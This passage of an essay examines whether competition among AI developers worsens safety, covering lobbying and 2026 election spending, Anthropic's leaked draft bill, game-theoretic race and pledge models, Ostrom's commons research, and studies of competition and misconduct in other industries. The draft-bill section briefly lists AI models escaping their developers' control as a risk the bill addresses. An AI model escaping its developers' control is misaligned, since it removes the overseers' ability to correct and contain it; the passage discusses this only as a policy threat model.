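Those who put more weight on selection reply that blaming the leaders changes little, even if they deserve it, because their successors would face the same incentives. Stigler, who did much to show that industries obtain their own rules, agreed. Economists of his time often denounced the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American transport, for favouring the railways. He compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He thought preaching to the commissioners was useless unless somebody also changed who supported them and what they gained by serving the railways.

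The reply has some historical support. Acemoglu and Robinson note that after independence, new elites in many African countries, and in some Latin American ones such as Bolivia and Mexico, continued the worst policies of their predecessors.

The reply works better for people who compete under a rule than for people who helped write it. A trucker in Texas could do nothing about the 7,000-pound limit, but the railway managers who influenced it could have asked for a different one. Leaders in similar positions also make different choices. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic supported a bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposed. The two companies' payoffs may differ, since Anthropic's reputation depends more on safety, so this example doesn't establish that leaders matter more than payoffs.

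### The 2026 elections

The American elections of November 2026 are a test of how much influence AI companies can buy. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress. These super PACs belonged mainly to two opposing networks.

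| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

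According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave its own money to a nonprofit connected with Public First, on the condition that the money not be used for elections.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In June he ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent over 40% of their primary money on this contest. Bores lost, although his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had defeated an author of AI regulation without clearly weakening the cause. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The spending could still have discouraged other lawmakers from writing AI bills,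 much as Stigler would expect, but nobody can observe which bills they decided not to write.

After June the committees became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where one party nearly always wins.

A committee that backs favourites will have a high win rate whether or not its money affects the results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports separate results for favourites and competitive races for Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency committees that the AI committees took as their model. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. For cryptocurrency and AI committees together, White found that most of the money in competitive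 races went to losers.

Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than they spent on any other contested race. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that public anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress that night, so many of these candidates might have lost whoever had paid for their advertisements. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

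Donors to candidates in safe seats may still have gained influence over legislation. A candidate who is sure to win doesn't need the money to get elected, but may remember who gave it when a bill comes up for a vote. This influence wouldn't show up in election results.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has asked for regulation for years, so its draft bill is a useful test of whether a leading developer will write rules that restrain it. In June 2026, the company urged Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). On 16 October, the news site Politico published a confidential draft of the bill, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

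*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check the developers and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

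Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. If he is right, the draft would create the same kind of selection among evaluators that people fear among developers. The rule about payment would not prevent this, because a developer that disliked a strict report could hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

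Hashim also objects that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would require a court to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does think the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape control.

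Both bills would override several state laws, including the RAISE Act. Public First had spent about $15 million to elect a co-author of that act, and a few months later the group's best-known backer was circulating a text that would replace it. Replacing the act could be defensible if the federal law were stronger, but the critics thought the proposed one was too weak.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to become law. He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

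Hashim thinks business interests won out over safety, but he also sees a company protecting itself from a government that had recently targeted it. Someone who cared only about safety might also want a court to check a government they distrusted. The motive is therefore hard to infer from the text, though the text favours the developer on every point the critics faulted.

### Asking for a rule and getting one

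Stigler's theory predicts that leading companies will ask for rules that suit them, and both cases fit. The companies had much more trouble getting those rules. One reason is that they wanted different laws and spent millions opposing each other in a single primary. Another is that a small, well-informed group read Anthropic's draft more closely than anyone else and got a promise to change it within days.

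Yet an industry that mainly wants to avoid regulation can succeed by stopping other people's bills, without winning elections or passing bills of its own. In 2026 it had help from a president who dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", as ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports. Leading the Future's central demand, overriding state laws, was harder to meet because it requires an act of Congress. The Senate had already removed one such provision from a bill, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

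The industry's clearest defeat was over data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on election day. Olson's argument helps to explain why, since a planned data centre has fairly few neighbours and each of them may face noise or a higher electricity bill. A catastrophe caused by a badly tested model would threaten everybody. If Olson is right that larger groups are harder to organise, the votes against data centres are weak evidence that the public could organise as well to demand careful testing.

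## The case that competitors can agree on better rules

Olson's argument about small groups implies that if a few AI developers can organise to lobby against a safety law, they can also organise to restrain themselves. The hard part is keeping an agreement that each of them would gain by breaking. People who think it can be done want to change the payoffs so that companies as selfish as they are now would choose restraint.

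### Fines and repeated dealing

Each of the two used-car dealers earns more by hiding faults: $14,000 a month instead of $10,000 if his rival is honest, and $9,000 instead of $7,000 if his rival hides faults too. An expected fine above $4,000 makes honesty more profitable whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only one case in five, the fine itself has to be above $20,000.

With an expected fine of 1, both dealers still deceive. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) reports a similar result from a model of AI companies, their users and a regulator. When fines and rewards are both small, the three end up in a non-cooperative outcome wherever they start. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users and developers who deal with each other repeatedly, and in that model weak enforcement also lets unsafe development persist.

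The dealers can also punish each other. Suppose each stays honest until the other deceives, and then deceives for ever. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. A dealer who breaks the agreement gains 4 this month and loses 1 in every later month, when he earns 9 instead of 10. Let δ be what a dollar next month is worth to him today, given his impatience and the chance that he will go out of business first. Honesty holds if the later losses are worth at least as much as the gain:

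δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 4, which means δ ≥ 0.8

If the rival takes *k* months to notice, the cheat collects 14 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.8.

| Months until the rival notices | Lowest δ at which honesty holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.98 |

A dealer with a δ of 0.95 stays honest if his rival would notice cheating within four months, but not if it would take five. An AI developer's skipped safety test could go unnoticed for much longer.

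### The fishers of Alanya

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied people who share a pasture, forest, fishery or water supply that they could ruin by taking too much. One of her cases is Alanya, Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked close to shore. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years working out a better system.

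Every September, the fishers drew lots for a list of named sites, spaced so that the nets at one site didn't block fish from reaching the next. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. Cheating was hard to hide because the fisher whose turn it was at a good site would arrive early and find the intruder. The other fishers supported the one whose turn it was, to protect their own turns, and they settled the few violations at the coffeehouse. Kaivanto (2018) found that such lotteries need further rules to be self-enforcing where some sites yield far more fish than others.

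Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with failed ones and proposed eight conditions for success. Frontier AI developers meet some of them.

| Ostrom's condition | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly: they are few, but they can't keep newcomers out |
| Rules suit local conditions, and benefits match contributions | Possible, though the same delay costs some developers more than others |
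| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | The developers can, but the public can't |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Weak: rivals see little of each other's testing |
| Penalties start small and increase | Possible, unless the first violation is a disaster |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Easy for a few companies to arrange |
| The government accepts their right to organise | Partly: competition law limits agreements between rivals |
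| Large systems consist of smaller groups within larger ones | Possible, through national and international bodies |

The developers' small number and large resources also help them reach an agreement in the first place. Impatience makes agreement harder, and a developer that expects a single winner has little reason to be patient. Fishers who empty the sea lose their own living, but much of the harm from a badly tested model could fall on people outside the developers' agreement.

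Ostrom found no trigger strategies in any of her cases. People kept the rules as long as most others did, and a first offender usually paid only a small fine. He learned from the fine that somebody was watching, which also reassured him that others would be caught. Leniency helps when people make mistakes. If there is a 5% chance each month that one dealer wrongly accuses the other, a trigger strategy will end their agreement after 20 months on average.

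Leniency is dangerous when a single violation can do great harm. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, farmers were tempted to break the dikes at night and take water. All the men, including the official guards, patrolled together every night until the drought ended. Rules to prevent the worst AI accidents would probably need similarly strict monitoring.

In Ostrom's comparison, none of the failed arrangements clearly met more than three of the conditions. However, she had derived the conditions from the successes, so this was not an independent test. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, describes a better test, in which her student Michael Cox reviewed 33 studies by other researchers. He found that 24 moderately or strongly supported the conditions and only one strongly contradicted them. But the studies covered forests, pastures,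 irrigation and fisheries, not rival companies. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives a reason to expect the conditions to apply more widely. It treats them as ways of changing selection so that groups suffer less from destructive competition among their members but can still experiment.

### Penalties and rewards in the race model

In the race model, a developer that skips safety work advances 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, but has a probability *p* of losing everything. When *p* is above 0.34, developers earn more if they all do the safety work, but imitation favours doing it only when *p* is above 0.78.

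In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but this slows them down too. Suppose it slows both sides by 1.5 steps a round. Neither then makes any progress, so the unsafe developer doesn't win the prize and earns nothing, while the punisher loses the 1 it spends on safety work. Two punishers racing each other still earn 51 each, and two unsafe developers earn 77 × (1 − *p*) each. If half the developers are punishers, the punishers average 25 and the unsafe developers average 38.5 × (1 − *p*). Imitation therefore favours the punishers once *p* is above 0.35, even though punishing a rival stops their own progress.

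The improvement may not last. Once every developer is safe, punishers earn the same as the others, so the punishers can disappear by chance. Unsafe work can then spread again.

Punishment can also leave all developers earning less. When *p* is low enough that they would all earn more by rushing, safe developers can still come to dominate if punishing does the punisher little harm and slows its target a lot. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but they count only the developers' earnings, not harm to outsiders.

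Safe developers can instead reward each other, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Han and colleagues found that rewards didn't cause over-regulation, but they usually reduced unsafe work less than punishment did. Rewards did better only when the giver gave up a lot of progress and the recipient gained much more, as when a developer gives up 1.5 steps to speed another up by 3. A developer that accepts help and gives none does better than one that helps, so helpers remain rare. The researchers recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk, and strong penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

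### Pledges

A regulator who doesn't know the risk could also penalize only developers that break a safety pledge. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a race in which two developers can first pledge to work safely. If both pledge, a developer that breaks its pledge faces a penalty. If either refuses, neither is penalized for skipping safety work, and even a developer that was willing to pledge skips it.

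Two developers that keep their pledge earn 51 each. A developer that refuses earns 77 × (1 − *p*), because its rival skips safety work as well. Pledging therefore earns more than refusing when *p* is above 0.34 and less when it is below, ignoring the small cost of making a pledge. The developers' joint interest changes at the same threshold. A developer that asks for a pledge learns what its rival intends before the race starts, while one that copies its rival's last move reacts too late.

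Cheats are the main problem. At a *p* of 0.6, a developer earns 61 if it breaks its pledge and goes unpunished, compared with 51 if it keeps the pledge. Han and colleagues found that some cheats survive if punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheat. A regulator can punish them instead, but the penalty has to be large enough. Slowing cheats by one step a round leaves them behind honest developers, while slowing them by half a step only brings them level. In the simulations, the smaller penalty left more unsafe work in the dilemma zone.

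Developers could also promise to give society a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI, under a proposal called the Windfall Clause. This could do a great deal of good, but by the race model's formulas it would hardly slow the race. Giving away half the prize lowers the upper threshold only from 0.78 to 0.77, because it halves the value of winning for safe and unsafe developers alike. Sharing the prize with the developers who lose would slow the race far more.

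*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI development does not have to become a race if companies have reasons to cooperate, for example on shared safety tests and joint searches for weaknesses in their models.

### When some developers have more influence

In these models, any developer can race or copy any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead arranged developers in networks, where each one races and copies only its neighbours. Giving every developer four neighbours changed little. But when a few developers had many more neighbours than the rest, unsafe work became much less common in the dilemma zone, though it did not disappear.

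The likely reason is that a well-connected developer loses out when its rivals copy its decision to skip safety work. Suppose it races 20 rivals and *p* is 0.6. If it skips safety work while they are all safe, it earns a total of about 1,220 a round. When its success leads them to copy it, its earnings fall to 616. If it is safe and they copy that, it earns 1,020.

When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of races, the effect almost vanished. The effect therefore depends on developers copying whoever earns most in total, even if that developer earns more only because it is in more races.

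Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers act safely whatever the others did, starting with the best connected. In short races, the first few conversions improved safety sharply and later ones added less. In very long races, converting the best-connected developer out of a thousand was usually enough to make everyone act safely. This happened even at low risk, where developers would have earned more by being unsafe. A regulator with a small staff might therefore start with the companies that others imitate most. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the result probably applies more to the many smaller companies that follow them.

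### A race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" relies on the same kind of influence. If a careful company succeeds, its rivals have a reason to copy its precautions. Customers and recruits may start to expect the same from other companies, and lawmakers can require what one company has shown to be affordable. The leader may have to make real sacrifices to set the example. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei defended the strategy by pointing out that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos for four months.

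The used-car dealers show how such a race can stop halfway. Suppose buyers reward honesty, so that an honest dealer earns 3 more than before. A dealer whose rival deceives now earns 10 by being honest and 9 by deceiving, so he becomes honest. But the rival then earns 14 by deceiving and would earn 13 by being honest, so he keeps deceiving. The reward would have to be above 4 to make the rival honest too. It may also shrink as honesty becomes common, because buyers no longer have to pay extra to find it.

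*Don't rely on a race to the top* argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every developer becomes safe enough, and calls this the adoption problem. Partial success still has some value. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

The leader also has to stay successful, which can weaken the example it sets. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written about three months after he left Anthropic, Zarkesh (2026) argues that people who believe their company is the safest have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromises on safety. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier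 forward as desirable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the company's safety framework, points out that Anthropic has always been able to drop key commitments if rivals don't make similar ones.

### Cheats, outsiders and cartels

An agreement is worth little if nobody can check whether its members keep it. Developers can easily tell whether a competitor has kept a promise not to release a model before June, but not whether it has kept a promise to test the model thoroughly. One of Amodei's proposals for legislation, listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), might help. It would put evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, though they would still need to be able to recognise a poor test.

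Companies that refuse to join are a separate problem. If five developers agree to test for eight weeks and a sixth does not, the five can keep their promise and risk losing the race, or break it, as the pledgers in the model do. Ostrom considered even Alanya's system fragile, partly because it did not limit the number of fishers.

A law can bind companies that would never sign an agreement, but it can also destroy an agreement that works. When Nepal nationalised its village forests to protect them, villagers felt they had lost control and began to overuse the forests. In 1978 the government started to return the forests to the villages, with encouraging results.

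Competitors may also agree on something that harms everyone else. The two dealers earn more by taking turns deceiving customers than by both staying honest, while customers lose 5 every month. Turn-taking is easier to sustain than honesty. A dealer earns 7 instead of 9 in his honest month, a loss of 2, and 14 instead of 9 the next month, a gain of 5. The agreement therefore holds when δ is at least 0.4, half the value needed to sustain honesty.

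AI developers could similarly use a safety agreement to delay cheaper products or demand tests that only the largest companies can afford. Competition authorities have good reason to distrust such agreements, but a blanket ban would also stop developers from agreeing to test for longer. An authority could instead approve agreements one at a time, letting rivals set a minimum testing period but not discuss prices. It would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether the proposed tests were necessary.

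## Does competition worsen conduct? Evidence from outside AI

The four positions disagree partly about a question of fact, whether people and companies behave worse when they face more competition. Experiments can isolate the effect of competition because the researcher decides who competes, but the stakes are small and the situation is artificial. In real industries people's livelihoods are at stake, but competition isn't assigned at random, so its effect is harder to separate from other causes.

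### The price of a mouse

In 2012, researchers in Bonn offered people money to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would normally have killed them. The researchers bought and cared for every mouse that a participant spared. Before deciding, participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas.

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, compared people who decided alone whether to let a mouse die for money with people who made that choice while trading. Of the 124 who decided alone, 46% accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. In a second group, a seller who held a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20. If they agreed, the mouse died, and if they didn't, neither got any money. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to take €10 or less. In a third group, seven buyers and nine sellers traded in one market, and the figure was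 76%, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. The price of a mouse's life also fell sharply in that market.

The comparison was flawed because people who decided alone did so once, while the traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted a seller as willing if he agreed to €10 or less in any round. A seller with only a 12% chance of agreeing in each round, at random, would have a 72% chance of being counted as willing after ten.

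Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, pointed out that almost the same share of mice died when people decided alone (45.9%) as when two people bargained (47.7%). Falk and Szech argued that a trade needs two willing people, so only 46% of 46%, or 21%, of the mice should be expected to die in the market. Breyer and Weimann replied that this figure is too low, because someone who insists on €14 can still trade with someone who will take €6. They also thought the "market" label belonged to the people who decided alone rather than to those who bargained, since most shoppers also accept or refuse a fixed price.

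Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied trading and repetition independently to separate their effects. Participants in Zurich could take a share of 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters give 60 francs for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table shows how many were willing, at least once, to give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

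| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining with a partner | 42% | 75% |

Repetition had a large effect and bargaining almost none. Many people who had ten chances took the money in some rounds and refused it in others, perhaps because a generous choice made them feel entitled to a selfish one. Those who decided alone can't have been copying anyone, because they didn't see anyone else's choices.

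This result undermines the comparison between individuals and pairs, but two people dividing a fixed sum have no rivals, so neither can lose the deal to somebody else. Bartling and colleagues did not repeat the market with seven buyers and nine sellers, where sellers did have to compete. In a reply to critics in *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (2013), Falk and Szech suggested that traders in such a market can tell themselves somebody else will sell if they don't, that they learn from each other what is acceptable, and that they share the guilt.

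Christoph Luetge and Hannes Rusch, the critics they were answering, objected that markets have different rules, and that these rules mostly determine the moral results. If Luetge and Rusch are right, no single experiment can show how markets in general affect people.

### Forty-five experiments at once

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, dealt with this problem by running many different experiments together. They invited research teams to design online experiments, each with a competitive and a non-competitive version. The organisers chose 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 were ready in time to run. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these 45 designs, about 400 to each.

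In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and the team measured how much they exaggerated. Participants earned 10 pence for each correct answer they claimed and, in the competitive version, another 70 pence if they claimed more than another participant. In another design, participants positioned sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. The competitive version offered a £10 prize for the best of 25 at the slider task.

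Across all the designs, competition worsened conduct by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147), which is a small effect. If conduct follows a bell curve, the average competitor behaved worse than about 53% of non-competitors. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

The effect also varied a great deal across designs. Eight designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made people behave worse, two that it made them behave better, and the other 35 were inconclusive. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.185 across designs, more than twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve conduct in about three designs out of ten. A team that runs only one experiment could therefore easily find the opposite of the average result.

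Behaving badly could help a participant win in 26 of the designs, as it did in the puzzle contest, but not in the other 19. If the claim about selection is right, there should be more harm in the first group. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference, but they warn that they had too few designs to detect one reliably. They also found no clear harmful effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

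The participants were strangers playing online for small sums. They had no businesses at risk of failing, and the task was short, so they had little time to find out what a successful rival did and copy it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to a contest than of how years of competition affect an industry.

### The lenient inspector

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of the test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less. They can still attract customers by passing cars that should fail, which harms everyone who breathes the exhaust. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year, and servicing and repairing a single car can bring in more than $2,000 a year.

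In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for area and for each car's model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points. About 700 of every 10,000 cars normally fail, and one more rival turned about nine of those failures into passes. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

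Bennett and colleagues could not observe fraud directly, so they compared groups of cars in which it should be more or less common. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the faults stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks. Cars built before 2001 could take the test with two of these checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made cheating harder. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. It also had almost no effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

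Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Bennett and colleagues take this as evidence that the other garages were competing for customers, and not just learning tricks from each other. But a police garage that learned a trick would have no reason to use it. The other garages could have learned tricks from their neighbours and used them to compete for customers.

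Garages in their first year reacted most strongly to competition. Each rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom, but their figures suggest this happens only in crowded places. With no rivals nearby, newcomers had a pass rate about one percentage point lower than established garages. By these estimates, a newcomer would need five rivals to become more lenient than an established garage, and the average garage had fewer than two.

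The main weakness is that garages choose where to open, and crowded areas may differ in ways the data don't show. Comparing older and newer cars reduces this concern, since both are driven in the same areas. The effect of an extra rival is also small compared with total cheating. Studies of an older test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. But even a garage with no close neighbour faces some competition, because its customers can drive to the next town.

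Carmakers cheat on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a statistical study of cars' actual emissions that found more cheating where competition was fiercer.

### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and investors read the rating for free. Agencies used to charge investors, many of whom want accurate ratings. In the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying made it easy for readers to share ratings, agencies switched to charging borrowers, who want high ones.

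Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated credit rating. Fitch's share of ratings in a typical industry then grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to measure how competition affected the other two agencies.

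The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself and allowed for changes in its finances, the figure was about one in nine.

Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. These figures come from one of several methods of calculation.

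Becker and Milbourn's explanation, which follows Klein and Leffler's theory, is that a new competitor makes a good reputation less profitable to keep. Mistakes also take a long time to discover, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the final repayment.

Fitch might instead have grown in industries where defaults were harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from the companies' accounts, and the predictions were no worse where Fitch was strong. However, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect on ratings and found that it depends on how one allows for differences between industries. This is a serious problem because the original comparison rests on only about two dozen industries. The evidence from credit ratings is therefore less secure than the evidence from garages.

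The study covered ordinary company bonds, not the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's itself complained about competition in some parts of the business. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes it as writing that the market "actually penalizes quality", because issuers hire whichever agency demands the least extra security for a top rating.

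Competition has improved other kinds of financial judgement. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found competition had good effects on analysts who advise investors about shares. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and soon learn whether a forecast was right. Another study they cite found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market.

### Racing to publish

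Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and most of the credit for a structure goes to the team that publishes it first. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used this field to study whether competition makes scientists rush. Teams deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected their data and when they submitted the structure. The time between the two dates shows how quickly they worked. The archive also contains technical measures of quality, such as how sharp the data are and how well the proposed structure fits them.

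Hill and Stein also estimated how important each project looked before anyone had finished it, by predicting its citations from what scientists already knew about the protein. They didn't use actual citation counts because those also depend on the quality of the finished work. Projects with more predicted citations attracted more competing teams, took less time and produced worse structures.

If important proteins had worse structures because they were harder to work on, one would expect them to take longer. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary university teams with structural genomics groups, whose task is to work out large numbers of structures and whose members depend less on publishing first. The decline in quality for the most promising structures was much smaller in these groups, though it should have been just as large if difficulty were the explanation.

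The comparison is imperfect because the groups chose different proteins and had different equipment and methods. But it gives a rough idea of how carefully scientists would work with less pressure from rivals. Nobody could observe how Boeing would have acted under less pressure. A rushed structure can still be useful, because it may let other researchers start designing a drug months earlier. Rushing does the most harm when they rely on a detail that turns out to be wrong.

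### Hospitals that compete for patients

In 2006, England's National Health Service began letting patients choose between hospitals for planned treatment. Hospitals received a fixed price for each patient, so they could not compete on price. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals with many others nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the change. Death rates fell more where patients had more hospitals to choose from. Patients there also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

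Comparing changes over time removes any lasting difference between city and country hospitals, but something else could have improved city hospitals in the same years. Another limitation is that one of the main measures was deaths after heart attacks, and heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital. These deaths are meant to reflect how well the whole hospital is run, which is reasonable, but it means the benefit must have spread from patients who could choose to those who couldn't.

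An earlier reform had the opposite result. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities and negotiated prices with them. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times, which the buyers could see, but their death rates after heart attacks, which nobody published at the time, rose.

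American liver transplant centres competed under a rule that gave priority to the sickest patients. Bennett and colleagues cite a study by their co-author Jason Snyder, which found that competition led centres to exaggerate how ill their patients were by putting them in intensive care unnecessarily. Because rival centres did the same, the extra intensive care left patients with much the same chances of a transplant as if every centre had been honest.

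### What separates the cases

The table compares the main cases by who chooses the supplier and what that person can judge.

| Case | Who chooses | What they can easily judge | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The car owner | Whether the car passed | More false passes |
| Credit ratings | The borrower, who pays | How high the rating is | Probably higher, less accurate ratings |
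| Advice on shares | Investors, who pay indirectly | Whether forecasts come true | Better advice |
| Protein structures | Journals and other scientists, who give credit | Who finished first | Faster, worse structures |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Health authorities, who pay | Price and waiting times | Shorter waits, more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | The patient, while the state pays | Some aspects of quality | Fewer deaths |

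A fixed price can't by itself explain why the results differed, because garages and English hospitals after 2006 both had one. When the price is fixed, providers compete on something else that the person choosing wants. Patients want to survive their operations, so hospitals competed partly by keeping more of them alive. Car owners want their cars to pass the emissions test, and when garages compete by passing cars that should fail, the pollution harms other people's lungs.

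Although the health authorities in the 1990s presumably wanted patients to survive too, good intentions were not enough, because they could see prices and waiting times but not death rates. In structural biology, other scientists can look up the quality of a structure, but the field still gives most of the credit to whoever comes first. Making quality visible therefore helps only if quality also affects who wins.

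This pattern fits six cases that differ in many other ways, and a long enough search through six cases will turn up some pattern. Share analysts, for example, differ from rating agencies both in who pays them and in how soon their mistakes show, so we can't tell from comparing them which matters more. A better test would change only one of these rules in a single industry. The two hospital reforms come closest, but they changed both prices and who did the choosing.

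### Copying or responding

These studies show that conduct changes with incentives, but none of them traces a harmful practice from one competitor to another. They therefore support the first step of the pessimistic claim much better than the second. A biologist who fears that another team will publish first can rush without knowing how carefully that team works. A rating agency can give more generous ratings because it has less profit to protect, even if it never looks at Fitch's ratings. In the simulation of careless laboratories, by contrast, methods did spread, but only because new laboratories inherited them.

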